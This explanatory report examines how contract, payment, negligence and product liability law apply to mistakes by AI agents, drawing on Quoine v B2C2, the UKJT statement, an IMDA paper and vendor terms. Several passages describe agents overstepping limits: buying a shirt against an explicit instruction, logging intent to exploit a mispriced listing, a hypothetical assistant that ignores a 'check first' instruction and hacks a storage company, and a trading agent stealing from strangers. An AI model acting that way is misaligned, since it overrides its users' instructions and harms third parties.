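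The CMA gives the example of an agent that handles refunds but sometimes overlooks the shop's extended returns period. It expects someone with suitable experience to review the agent's exchanges with customers regularly, and the business to correct the agent's instructions quickly if it finds a problem. These steps might not have prevented the 18,000 false refund and cancellation messages described earlier, which went out in under six hours. The guidance covers dealings with consumers, so it would not apply to a dispute between the wholesaler and a supplier.

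### Trades at 250 times the market price

A business can sometimes escape a contract if it made a mistake and the other side knew. That rule is hard to apply when software made the contract without any person knowing. The leading case is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided by four to one.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the standing offers to buy and sell on it. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update them in its pricing program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders, so few offers remained. On 19 April, the exchange's software calculated that two customers might not be able to repay their loans and bought Ether for them at the best price available.

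The remaining offers came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software fell back on a preset price of 10 bitcoin per Ether when it could not find enough market data. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 Ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Under Quoine's terms, completed orders were irreversible. Quoine argued that a risk notice on its website allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value". The court held that the company had not given users enough notice of this for it to be part of the contract, so Quoine had to rely on the law of mistake.

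Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term, such as the price, and the other side actually knew of the mistake. If the other side didn't know but should have, a court can set the contract aside only if that side also acted unconscionably.

The majority looked for this knowledge in the programmer. B2C2's software was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so its behaviour followed from what its programmer had written. The court asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept such an offer, and whether the programmer meant to take advantage of that mistake. It considered the whole period from the writing of the program until the trades, in case anyone had learned of a mistake and let the software keep running.

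Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had written almost all of the software. The trial judge accepted that Boonen chose the 10-bitcoin price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen thought a trade at that price was unlikely and had not planned to profit from other people's errors, so the defence failed. The majority also held that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract. In the majority's view, traders who let software make their contracts, without keeping a right to review them, can't ask a court to review them afterwards.

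The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, wrote that "computers are outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have had to conclude that the trades resulted from a fundamental error. B2C2's own reaction showed that the answer was yes. The next morning, Boonen sent Quoine an email with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". The majority gave the email little weight because it came after the trades. Mance would have let Quoine cancel the trades, since nobody had suggested that this would harm B2C2 or anyone else.

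### An agent whose choices nobody programmed

The majority's test is binding law in Singapore only for deterministic software. An AI agent may produce a different quantity or price each time it is given the same records, and no programmer chose any of them. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop, particularly for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own". The rulings on Perplexity's agent and Liang's chatbot did not address the problem of outputs that no programmer chose.

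Suppose a supplier mistakenly lists a €48 product at €4.80, and the wholesaler's agent orders 1,000 units overnight. Under the majority's test, a court would ask whether anyone who built or ran the agent knew about such mistakes and meant to exploit them. The answer would usually be no, because the developer trained a general model, the system provider built a purchasing product, and the wholesaler told the agent to keep the shelves full. The wholesaler would then get the goods for €43,200 less than the supplier meant to charge.

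That result would be odd if the agent's log contained the words "price is probably an error, order before they fix it", because the same words from a human buyer would be strong evidence of actual knowledge. A court could treat the log as evidence of what the wholesaler knew, but the majority examined only what people knew, and an agent's written reasoning can be unreliable. The supplier would have a stronger case if the wholesaler had told its agent to look for pricing errors, because then a person would have intended to exploit them.

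Under Mance's test, a court does not need to look for a programmer. The test works the same way for an AI agent, an old trading program or a mixture of both, so it is a better fit for agents whose choices nobody planned. Its drawback is that some errors are hard to identify. A price 250 times the market rate is plainly an error, but a price 30% below it might be a promotion. The test is also less suitable once someone has resold the goods, and Mance recognised that a court could then refuse to reverse the deal.

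Until courts settle the matter, firms can set their own rule for cancelling mistaken orders. The wholesaler and its suppliers could let either side cancel an order within two working days if its price is more than 30% above or below the last agreed price. They should put this rule in the contract itself, since Quoine lost partly because its cancellation right appeared only in a separate notice.

### The product at 85% off

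Most customers who ordered the flagship device at 85% off, in the incident described earlier, were presumably people who saw the price themselves, so a court would not need to ask about a programmer. It would first check whether a contract existed, because many shops' terms treat an order as an offer that the shop can still refuse.

If the shop had already accepted the orders, the answer could vary by customer. Under the Singapore test, a court can infer that a customer knew of the mistake from the circumstances, including the customer's experience and what a reasonable person would have realised. Deliberately ignoring the obvious also counts as knowledge. A customer who ordered ten devices and told friends to hurry before the shop noticed would probably lose, but one who bought a single device during the November sales might have believed the offer was real.

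The company was American, and US contract law may be more favorable to it. Under the principles that UETA's drafters cite from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a mistaken party may be able to cancel the contract if the other side had reason to know of the mistake and the mistaken party did not bear the risk of it. "Reason to know" is easier to prove than actual knowledge.

Suppose some customers had used AI shopping agents, which ordered the device without showing them the price. Under the majority's approach in *Quoine*, those customers could be in a better position than the ones who saw the price, because they did not know about the mistake and their agents' programmers had probably not planned for it. Mance's test would treat both groups alike.

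### Getting the money back

A mistaken payment is often easier to undo than a mistaken purchase. To claim for unjust enrichment in Singapore, a claimant must show that the other side received a benefit at the claimant's expense and that keeping it would be unjust. The wholesaler appears to have such a claim for its €480 overpayment if its contract requires payment only for goods delivered, because the supplier had no right to the money. It has no such claim for the €4,800 it spent on 100 unneeded units, because it owed the supplier that sum under a valid contract. The unjust enrichment claim in *Quoine* also failed because the trades were valid.

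If the supplier can't or won't repay, the wholesaler might ask its bank for a refund. The wholesaler would then have to argue that it never authorised the payment.

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives an example of how difficult this can be. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The user had authorised the task and may have given the agent's application access to the shop weeks earlier. The shop sees valid access and completes the sale. It doesn't see the instruction not to buy, which stays with the company providing the agent.

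Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a legal briefing, sets out the binding US rules:

| Payment | US law | If the agent goes beyond its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic transfer from a consumer's account | Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E | The law presumes that the consumer authorised it if they gave the agent their credentials |
| Consumer credit card | Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z | The payment is authorised if whoever started it had actual, implied or apparent authority |
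| Commercial payment order or wire transfer | Uniform Commercial Code, Article 4A, as enacted by the states | The payment generally binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith |

The shirt buyer would therefore probably do better paying by credit card than by bank transfer. Cardholders can dispute charges for goods they have not accepted or that did not arrive as agreed, and the shop usually bears the loss. A US wholesaler paying suppliers by wire would have little chance of recovering the money from its bank if its agent had used the right credentials and passed the agreed security check. Customers can limit later losses by telling the bank as soon as they withdraw the agent's access.

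Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (2015), which member states have written into national law, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The bank's record that someone used the customer's credentials is not necessarily enough to prove consent.

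The shirt buyer could argue that they consented only to a search, while the bank could reply that the buyer had given the agent the means to pay. The directive does not mention AI agents, so the outcome is uncertain. Business customers can agree with their bank to give up some of these protections, including the rule on proof. A European wholesaler should therefore check its bank contract before connecting an agent to its account.

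Neither the US rules nor the EU directive settles disputes between a user and the company that provides the agent. Mondaq considers these disputes the larger risk in the US. Visa now requires companies that offer agent payments to verify the user's instruction, enforce its limits and keep records. A provider that follows these rules will probably avoid penalties from Visa, but its customers can still claim that it exceeded their instructions.

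### What a signed mandate can prove

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in 2025, is meant to provide better evidence of consent. The user signs a digital record called a mandate. If the user is present at checkout, the mandate can cover the exact basket and price. If the agent will buy something later, the mandate sets limits, such as the type of product and the maximum price. The signature shows that someone with the user's key approved those terms and that nobody has changed them since.

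A mandate would help the shirt buyer if it included the instruction "no purchase" and the shop had to check it before taking payment. It would help the wholesaler much less. If the wholesaler signs a mandate for orders of up to €5,000 from approved suppliers, and the agent spends €4,800 on stock that nobody needs, the mandate proves that the wholesaler consented to purchases of this kind, which makes the order harder to dispute.

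A signature also cannot prove that the mandate matches what the user meant. If a user asks for "something smart for a wedding, not too expensive" and the software turns this into "suit, maximum €900", the user may sign without noticing the figure. Luitel recommends that the agent provider keep the original request and show the user the structured version before the agent starts, so that an investigator can later compare the two. AP2 does not specify who bears the loss or how long each company must keep its records.

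Luitel's other proposals are meant to connect those records. Each task would have its own reference number, which the agent provider, the shop and the payment service would all store. The shop would check the user's limits before completing the sale, and each company would keep its records in a form that reveals later changes. The user would get a plain receipt explaining, for example, that the agent tried to buy a shirt and the shop blocked the purchase.

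A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), would require some of this. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026. It covers "custodial user agents", which act for a user under documented, limited and revocable authority. These agents would generally have to keep real-time records of what they do. The bill would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for proving that a user gave an agent authority and for keeping auditable records.

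Luitel mainly criticizes the bill for not expressly requiring companies to link their records from the user's instruction to the final payment. The shirt buyer could then have accurate records from the agent provider, the shop and the payment service, and still be unable to prove that the purchase broke the instruction.

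## Who must compensate people harmed by an agent's error?

An agent's mistake can also cause a loss that cancelling a deal won't repair. Suppose a bakery in England pays a bookkeeping firm to handle its bills. The firm's agent confuses two suppliers with similar names and sends £20,000 meant for the flour mill to a company that has since gone bankrupt. The unpaid mill stops deliveries for a week, and a café that buys the bakery's bread loses £900 of sales.

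The bakery will look first at its contract with the bookkeeper. If no contract settles who is liable, courts in England, Singapore and the US mostly apply the law of negligence, which covers loss caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, that the breach caused the loss, and that the type of loss was foreseeable.

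English courts do not appear to have applied these rules to an AI failure yet. The most detailed prediction of how they would is the Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which six barristers drafted for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT). The UKJT published it on 7 July 2026. It covers the private law of England and Wales and does not bind any court. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the team had avoided giving an opinion on what the law should be.

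### Duty of care and purely financial loss

The bookkeeper almost certainly owes the bakery a duty of care, because it agreed to look after the bakery's payments. Using an agent makes little difference to that duty. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the UKJT's example of a radiologist, who owes a patient the same duty whether or not they use AI to help read the scan.

The café's position is much weaker. Its lost sales are a pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss that does not result from personal injury or property damage. English courts generally allow negligence claims for such losses only if the defendant took on a responsibility to the claimant. According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, the UKJT's January draft required a "special relationship" between the defendant and the claimant. The bookkeeper has never dealt with the café, so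 it probably owes the café nothing. The café may still have a claim against the bakery if the bakery promised to deliver.

The English case *Spartan Steel* (1972) illustrates the rule. Contractors carelessly cut a power cable and stopped a steel factory for more than 14 hours. The Court of Appeal let the factory recover for the metal spoiled in its furnace and the profit lost on that metal. It refused £1,767 for four more batches that the factory could not make while the power was off, although the contractors could have foreseen that loss just as easily. One reason for the rule is that a single cut cable can stop a hundred businesses. Courts are unlikely to relax it for AI, because a faulty agent product can serve thousands.

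Singapore's courts have used the same test for physical and financial loss since *Spandeck* (2007). They ask whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the parties were closely enough connected, and whether any policy reason counts against a duty. The café's claim would probably fail on the second question. US rules vary by state. California's supreme court, for example, held in 2019 that businesses could not recover in negligence for purely financial losses caused by a gas leak.

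A claim is also harder to bring against companies further up the supply chain. The UKJT thought that the maker of a narrowly targeted application might owe a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, hard for users to spot and harmful. Its example was software for reading medical scans, where the harm is physical. The bakery lost only money, so it would also have to show that the system provider had taken on a responsibility to it, even though the provider dealt only with the bookkeeper. The developer of the underlying model is an even less likely target, because a general-purpose model has so many uses.

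The UKJT also suggested that a company that issues updates to fix known risks is more likely to have taken on a duty of care. This could discourage companies from fixing their software. A&O Shearman thinks the risks of holding back a fix will usually be greater, since doing so makes losses more likely and could itself count as careless if a court found that the company owed a duty of care anyway.

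### When is a wrong decision a careless one?

The bakery must then show that the bookkeeper fell below the standard of a reasonably competent firm. The wrong payment alone does not prove this. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that, for false statements by chatbots, the UKJT would look for carelessness in the design, testing and deployment of the system rather than in the output itself. A court could treat a wrong payment the same way.

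This could make the bakery's claim harder to win than if a human clerk had made the mistake. An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's negligence at work, so it must pay even if it trained and supervised the employee well. But the UKJT concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system is not a legal person and cannot commit a legal wrong. The employer is still liable if an employee sets up or supervises the agent carelessly. If everyone was careful and the agent still sent the money to the wrong company, the bakery could lose a claim that it would have won if a careless clerk had made the mistake.

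The bakery's contract may close this gap. The bookkeeper promised to do the work with reasonable care, and a court might apply that standard to the payment itself as well as to the choice of software.

This defence is weaker against what lawyers call non-delegable duties, because the party that owes such a duty remains responsible when it hands the work to someone else. In the UKJT's example, a hospital trust uses another company's diagnostic tool, and a fault in the tool harms a patient. The trust can't escape liability by blaming the developer, though it can seek a contribution from the developer afterwards. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that this holds even if the trust was not negligent in allowing the tool. It is less clear whether the trust is liable if the developer was careful too, because *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) summarises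 the leading case as making the first party liable for the other's negligence. These duties are rare and mostly protect people such as patients, pupils and prisoners, so the bakery probably can't rely on one.

Reasonable care by a professional using AI will normally include investigating the system, understanding roughly how it works, testing it on the task and overseeing its output. Courts will rely on expert witnesses and industry guidance for the details. An expert in the bakery's case might ask whether competent bookkeepers compare the account number on each payment with the supplier's record. Ordinary code can make this comparison, so a firm that left it out would struggle to defend itself. The UKJT's draft accepted that there may be a limit to how much a professional can reasonably check, but added that sometimes the right course is not to use AI at all.

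A firm's own rules may count against it. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Negligence AI can courts keep up* warns US companies that claimants may cite internal AI policies as evidence of how much care the company owed. If the bookkeeper's policy requires a person to approve every payment above £4,000 and nobody looked at this payment, the bakery has a much easier case.

A professional can also be negligent for not using AI. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) quotes the UKJT's example of a solicitor who fails to advise a client to consider an AI tool for reviewing large volumes of documents. The test is what a competent member of the profession would have done, so it depends on what has become normal practice. A&O Shearman expects liability mainly where the choice of tool could make a major difference to the outcome, as when a radiologist does not use a system that could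 have detected a cancer. An accountant who searches 10,000 invoices for duplicates by hand might face such a claim once most competitors use software to do this.

### Proving that carelessness caused the loss

The bakery must show that the loss probably would not have happened if the bookkeeper had been careful. This is easy if the bookkeeper left out the check on account numbers, because that check would have stopped the payment.

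The bakery's case is much harder to prove if its complaint is that the firm tested the agent too little. Suppose the agent confuses suppliers once in 2,000 payments, and a careful firm would have tested it on 300. The chance that those 300 would have included at least one such error is 1 − (1 − 1 ÷ 2,000)³⁰⁰, or about 14%. The firm was careless to skip the test, but running it probably would not have prevented the loss. The bakery would have to persuade the court that a careful firm would have tested nearly 1,400 payments, enough for a 50% chance of finding an error.

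The UKJT suggested that experts could run simulations with different inputs or safeguards to help establish what caused a loss. If an agent makes the wrong payment in 150 of 200 runs under the original set-up but in only 10 of 200 with a missing safeguard added, the safeguard would probably have prevented the loss. Such a test requires the original model, instructions and records, which a firm may have replaced by the time a case reaches court.

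Missing records can harm the defendant's case. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), an employer had failed to measure noise levels on its ships, and the Court of Appeal held that judges should view a deaf former worker's evidence benevolently. According to Mandagere, the UKJT thought that courts might do the same where an application developer should have recorded an agent's inputs, or a professional should have noted why an output seemed reliable. The principle applies only if the defendant had a duty to keep the record, so a missing log would not help the bakery if no careful firm would have kept one.

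Even complete records sometimes don't show why a model did what it did. English courts have relaxed the normal test for causation when scientific evidence could not establish what caused the harm. In *Fairchild* (2002), workers had inhaled asbestos while working for several employers, and nobody could tell which exposure had caused their cancer. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer's breach to have materially increased the risk. The courts have not applied this rule outside personal injury, so it is unlikely to help a business that has lost money.

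The final statement also discusses material contribution to damage, which matters when several parties were careless. In the UKJT's example, two waste plants, one run by people and one by an AI system, carelessly discharge equal amounts into a river and together push pollution over a threshold. For a financial example, suppose a supplier can survive a shortfall of £70,000, and three customers' agents each wrongly hold back £40,000. One agent's mistake alone would not have ruined the supplier, but any two would have, so each customer could say that the supplier would have failed even without that customer's mistake. Under the material contribution rule, each can still be liable. The rule helps only with causation, so the supplier would still have to prove that each customer owed it a duty and was careless.

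In theory, an agent's own decision could also break the causal link between a company's carelessness and the loss, just as a criminal's decision to stab someone usually breaks the link between the knife's manufacturer and the injury. The UKJT preferred to compare autonomous AI to a child, whose limited autonomy does not usually break the link even when the child acts deliberately. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the UKJT's conclusion that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

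Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* seems to go too far in taking this to mean that a developer's risk of liability grows with the autonomy of its system. Freshfields reports that the UKJT drew its conclusion when discussing causation. A claimant would still have to prove duty and breach, which the UKJT thinks will usually be difficult against the developer of a general-purpose model. A&O Shearman also reports that the UKJT expects courts to find it harder to hold providers liable for highly autonomous agents unless the law develops.

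If the bakery was careless too, a court can reduce its damages for contributory negligence, but cannot reject the whole claim on that ground. The UKJT's examples include a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing it is hazardous, and a user who fails to step in when errors first appear. Suppose the bookkeeper had sent the bakery a list of payments to confirm, and the bakery replied "fine" without reading it. A court that put a quarter of the blame on the bakery would award £15,000 of the £20,000.

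### Unforeseeable harm, or an unforeseeable route to it

Agents sometimes fail in ways that nobody predicted, but the resulting harm can still be foreseeable in law, because normally only the type of harm has to be foreseeable, not the manner in which it came about. Singapore's IMDA draws this distinction in a May 2026 discussion paper, which is not binding and recommends no policy. The paper covers the issue more fully than the UKJT's commentators do.

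The paper relies partly on *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a Scottish case decided by the House of Lords. Workmen left an open manhole with paraffin lamps around it, and a boy knocked a lamp in and suffered burns in an explosion. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children might play, so the boy won. Similarly, the bookkeeper could foresee that its agent might send money to the wrong company. It doesn't matter that nobody foresaw the confusion over two similar names.

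IMDA gives the example of a trading agent that unexpectedly steals from other users' accounts. The company that deployed it could foresee financial loss, if only from bad trades. But those trades would lose its client's money, whereas the agent stole from strangers. Even if both losses count as the same type of harm, the strangers would still have to show that the company owed them a duty.

Some members of IMDA's working group went further and argued that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, so companies that develop or deploy them have foreseen and accepted the risk. This would help claimants, but it would also remove most of the limit that foreseeability is meant to place on liability, because any harm would count as foreseeable. But according to the paper, foreseeability is likely to remain a problem unless someone can define the type of harm. If an agent causes an unforeseeable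 type of harm, the person harmed may have to bear the loss because nobody is liable.

### Dividing responsibility by control

IMDA's group tested these rules on an invented case. A user asks an AI personal assistant to sign up for a popular class and tells it to check before doing anything sensitive. The assistant needs a file that is unavailable because an online storage company is doing maintenance. Instead of waiting for the user, who is asleep, the assistant breaks into the company's system. The break-in leaks people's data, and both they and the company lose money.

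The group started with what each party controlled and asked what reasonable care would have required of it.

| Party | What reasonable care might include | Why the answer is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Train the model to follow instructions, block illegal acts, and disclose known weaknesses | It can't see how others will use the model |
| Tool provider | Supply a browser tool that works, and perhaps block known harmful sites | The tool did exactly what the agent told it to |
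| System provider | Test whether the assistant obeys users, and add approval features | It had warned users that agents may act unexpectedly |
| User | Ask for confirmation of important steps, and watch the assistant | Constant watching would defeat the purpose of having it |
| Storage company | Take standard security measures | It may have to prepare for agents as well as people |

The group proposed judging the user by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". This user had told the assistant to ask first, and the assistant's written reasoning shows that it noticed the instruction but went ahead without asking. If that reasoning is reliable, a better-worded instruction would have made no difference.

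The system provider had more control, but control doesn't automatically create a duty of care. The storage company and the people whose data leaked had no relationship with the system provider, and a duty to all of them would be close to a duty to the whole world. The group countered that companies intend these products for use at scale and people expect the companies to keep fixing faults, but it did not settle where such a duty would end.

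The group also considered the possibility that every party had taken reasonable care and the break-in happened anyway. In that case, a fault-based system compensates nobody.

### The case for strict liability

Under strict liability, a claimant has to show only that a defined event, such as a defect or an activity, caused the harm, and does not have to prove carelessness. IMDA's group was divided over whether strict liability suits AI agents.

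Supporters argue first that proving which of several companies made a mistake, and what that mistake was, may cost a customer far more than the loss. According to an essay in Noema, general US law makes AI developers liable only if they omit a well-established precaution that the claimant can prove would have prevented the injury. A developer that takes all the standard precautions can therefore avoid liability even if its engineers know that those precautions often fail.

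Errors that remain after reasonable care also cost somebody money. Suppose an agent makes a million payments a year for its deployer's customers, and despite good testing one in 10,000 is wrong and costs a customer £500. The 100 affected customers lose £50,000 in total. Under negligence they bear the whole loss, whereas under strict liability the deployer compensates them and can recover the money by charging 5p more per payment.

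In 1980, the economist Steven Shavell gave a further reason for making companies pay even when they have been careful. A company that pays only when it is careless has little reason to consider how much of a risky activity to carry out. If it must pay for every error, it has to consider whether letting the agent handle the riskiest payments is worthwhile.

Strict liability gives companies a reason to invest in testing, because they pay less compensation if their agents make fewer errors. In the example, a deployer that halves its error rate pays £25,000 instead of £50,000. The objection that strict liability treats companies the same whether or not they invest in testing is stronger when the party that pays can't reduce the errors, as when a small bookkeeper must pay for a weakness in a model that it can't retrain.

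Users might also become careless if someone else always pays, though reducing their compensation for contributory negligence would partly prevent this. The most serious concern is open-ended liability. The law has traditionally reserved strict liability for defective products and dangerous activities, whose likely harms are fairly well known, but a general-purpose agent can cause many kinds of loss to many people. Some firms might respond to that risk by not offering agents at all. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the common law's most flexible tool, though mainly for physical injury.

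### Caps, presumptions and paying first

IMDA's group discussed several compromises. A legislature could cap the amount a company owes, or limit strict liability to high-risk uses or to products sold to consumers. It could also limit liability to losses one or two steps removed from the agent. Under a one-step limit, the bakery could recover its £20,000, but the café could not recover its £900.

Another option is to keep the fault requirement but presume fault in some cases. The bakery might have to show only that the agent sent its money to the wrong company, and the bookkeeper would then have to prove it had taken reasonable care. This would help claimants most when the defendant holds all the records. A careful bookkeeper would still win, so the bakery would not be compensated for errors that nobody could reasonably have prevented.

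A third possibility is that one company pays the victim and then recovers what it can from the others. The bookkeeper would pay the bakery £20,000. If a court later decided that the system provider was 30% responsible, the bookkeeper would get £6,000 back. The bakery would avoid years of argument over technical evidence, but the bookkeeper would take on the risk that the system provider is insolvent or has excluded its liability by contract. IMDA's group thought deciding which company should pay first would be complex.

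For a business like the bakery, combining a presumption with payment by the company it dealt with would solve most of the practical difficulties. Neither measure would help the café unless the law also changed the rule on purely financial loss. A strict liability law can exclude these losses too, as the EU's new directive does.

### What the EU's product liability rules cover

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, expressly including software, whether installed or used online. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date.

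The directive gives only natural persons a right to compensation, and only for certain kinds of damage. The table applies these rules to losses a defective agent might cause.

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Injury to a person, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Burst pipes in a family's home after an agent turns off the heating | Yes |
| Burst pipes in a building used only for business | No |
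| Deletion of a family's photographs | Yes |
| Deletion of a company's customer database | No |
| A payment sent to the wrong company | No |
| An overcharge to a shopper, with no other damage | No |

The directive covers financial losses that follow from covered damage, such as wages lost after an injury. But under its preamble, pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. Most mistakes by business agents therefore fall outside the directive, including the bakery's lost £20,000, the wholesaler's €480 overpayment and the deletion of PocketOS's database.

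Where the directive applies, it makes claims much easier. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the claimant shows this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A manufacturer can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may restrict this defence.

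The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Liability Directive Executive Summary* describes it as covering damage caused by an AI system's output or by its failure to produce one. The directive would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so national law still governs claims for careless use of an agent, and the results can differ sharply between countries. French law has no general bar on recovering purely financial loss, while Germany's main negligence provision protects health, property and similar rights but does not cover purely financial loss.

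The UK has not adopted the new directive. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but the UKJT thought it unlikely to cover AI that is not part of a physical product. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing this. Singapore's product liability rules don't cover losses from AI.

### Cases and bills in the United States

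At a panel in Washington in October 2026, Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said that under existing law "the lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company". Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that the speakers were much less sure what happens when no person intended an agent's harmful act. US courts have so far addressed discrimination and personal injury more than ordinary business errors.

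In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which provides software that screens job applicants, rather than the employers that had rejected his applications. In July 2024, a federal court in California allowed claims under federal discrimination laws to proceed because employers had allegedly handed part of their hiring to Workday, which could make it their agent in the legal sense. In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. The court did not decide in either ruling whether the software had discriminated.

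If the theory succeeds, a system provider could be directly liable to people harmed by decisions that its customers delegated to it. Those people would not have to prove negligence or get around the rule on purely financial loss, because the discrimination statutes create their own claims. The bakery could not use the theory, because no discrimination statute covers a misdirected payment.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned the death of a 14-year-old boy who had used the company's chatbot app. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against the developer, treating the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial verdict or appeal ruling on that point. Even if other courts agree that AI software is a product, most states do not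 allow product liability claims in tort for purely financial loss.

In California, AB 316 has barred one possible defence since 1 January 2026. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that it took reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly to blame. A Californian bookkeeper couldn't defeat the bakery's claim by saying "the agent did it by itself", but the bakery would still have to prove its case.

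Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a federal bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, on 1 October 2026, and Dickinson Wright still described it as a proposal on 9 November. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would apply the federal computer crime law to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. Developers could face criminal and civil liability if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The bill would not apply to an agent that uses its own valid login to send a payment to the wrong company.

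Other proposals are broader. The Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* says that the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that a House Democrat released a draft on 7 October that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. For a business that has lost money, the most important detail in any such law will be whether it counts purely financial loss as harm.

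## How do vendor contracts and insurance divide the loss?

A deployer that has compensated a customer, or sold its own goods too cheaply, will want to recover the money from the vendor that supplied the agent. How much it can recover depends mainly on their contract, which the vendor usually wrote. The contract doesn't bind outsiders, who can still sue under the rules in the previous section.

### What the large providers promise

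The main clauses are much the same at two of the largest AI providers. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with OpenAI's May 2025 *Services Agreement*. A warranty is a promise about the product, and an indemnity is a promise to cover the cost of a third party's claim.

| Clause | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for outputs | Customer must judge whether outputs suit its purpose and whether a person should review them | Customer is "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for judging their accuracy |
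| Warranty | Services and outputs come "as is", with no promise of accuracy | Services will broadly match their documentation, with no promise that outputs are accurate |
| Excluded losses | Indirect and consequential losses, including lost profits and revenue | Indirect and consequential losses, including lost profits |
| Cap on liability | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Amount paid in the 12 months before the event |
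| Cap does not apply to | Indemnities | Indemnities, unpaid fees, gross negligence and wilful misconduct |
| Provider's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |

Anthropic's terms were still dated 17 June 2025 when ConductAtlas, an archive of company terms, captured them in October 2026. OpenAI has a later version dated 1 January 2026, according to the Loyal Agents project. The trade publication Reworked describes a similar pattern at Microsoft and Google.

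Indemnity clauses can make a customer cover the vendor's losses as well as its own. OpenAI's customers must cover, without a cap, claims against OpenAI that relate to their own applications or content. If a retailer's agent misled a shopper who then sued OpenAI, the retailer might have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages. Anthropic's customers have a narrower duty, limited to claims about their inputs or about uses that break Anthropic's policies. But Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that those policies now require a person with authority to change Claude's recommendations in high-risk financial, legal and health work. A lender that let Claude reject applicants without such a person could have to defend Anthropic if a rejected applicant sued Anthropic.

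Meta planned to introduce terms in autumn 2026 under which customers would be "solely responsible for and assume any and all risks" of its AI features (National Law Review, *Meta's New Commercial Terms*, 2026). Those terms are not in force, because Meta had suspended them by 5 November (Search Engine Journal, *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*, 2026). On 9 November, Dickinson Wright warned that an unnamed provider's updated terms made business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, a description that fits Meta's suspended terms.

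Meta may well reinstate the clause. Its *Our Approach to Updating Our Commercial Terms of Service* (2026) attributes the pause to concerns from news publishers and others about its web crawlers, and promises further talks on revised terms in early 2027. Meta's current terms for AI-generated advertisements already make advertisers "solely responsible" for deciding whether the material they use is correct. The suspended version also covered changes made by features that Meta switches on automatically, although Meta said advertisers could switch individual features off. Meta's separate Business AI Terms, which it did not pause, require businesses to indemnify Meta for claims arising from their AI agents.

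OpenAI's terms for its new ChatGPT Business Hub contain a release, in which a business gives up certain claims. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that OpenAI narrowed the release on 18 November to claims arising from the business's own AI agent. One lawyer told Digiday that customers could still sue for money under the new wording, so it is uncertain exactly which claims the release covers.

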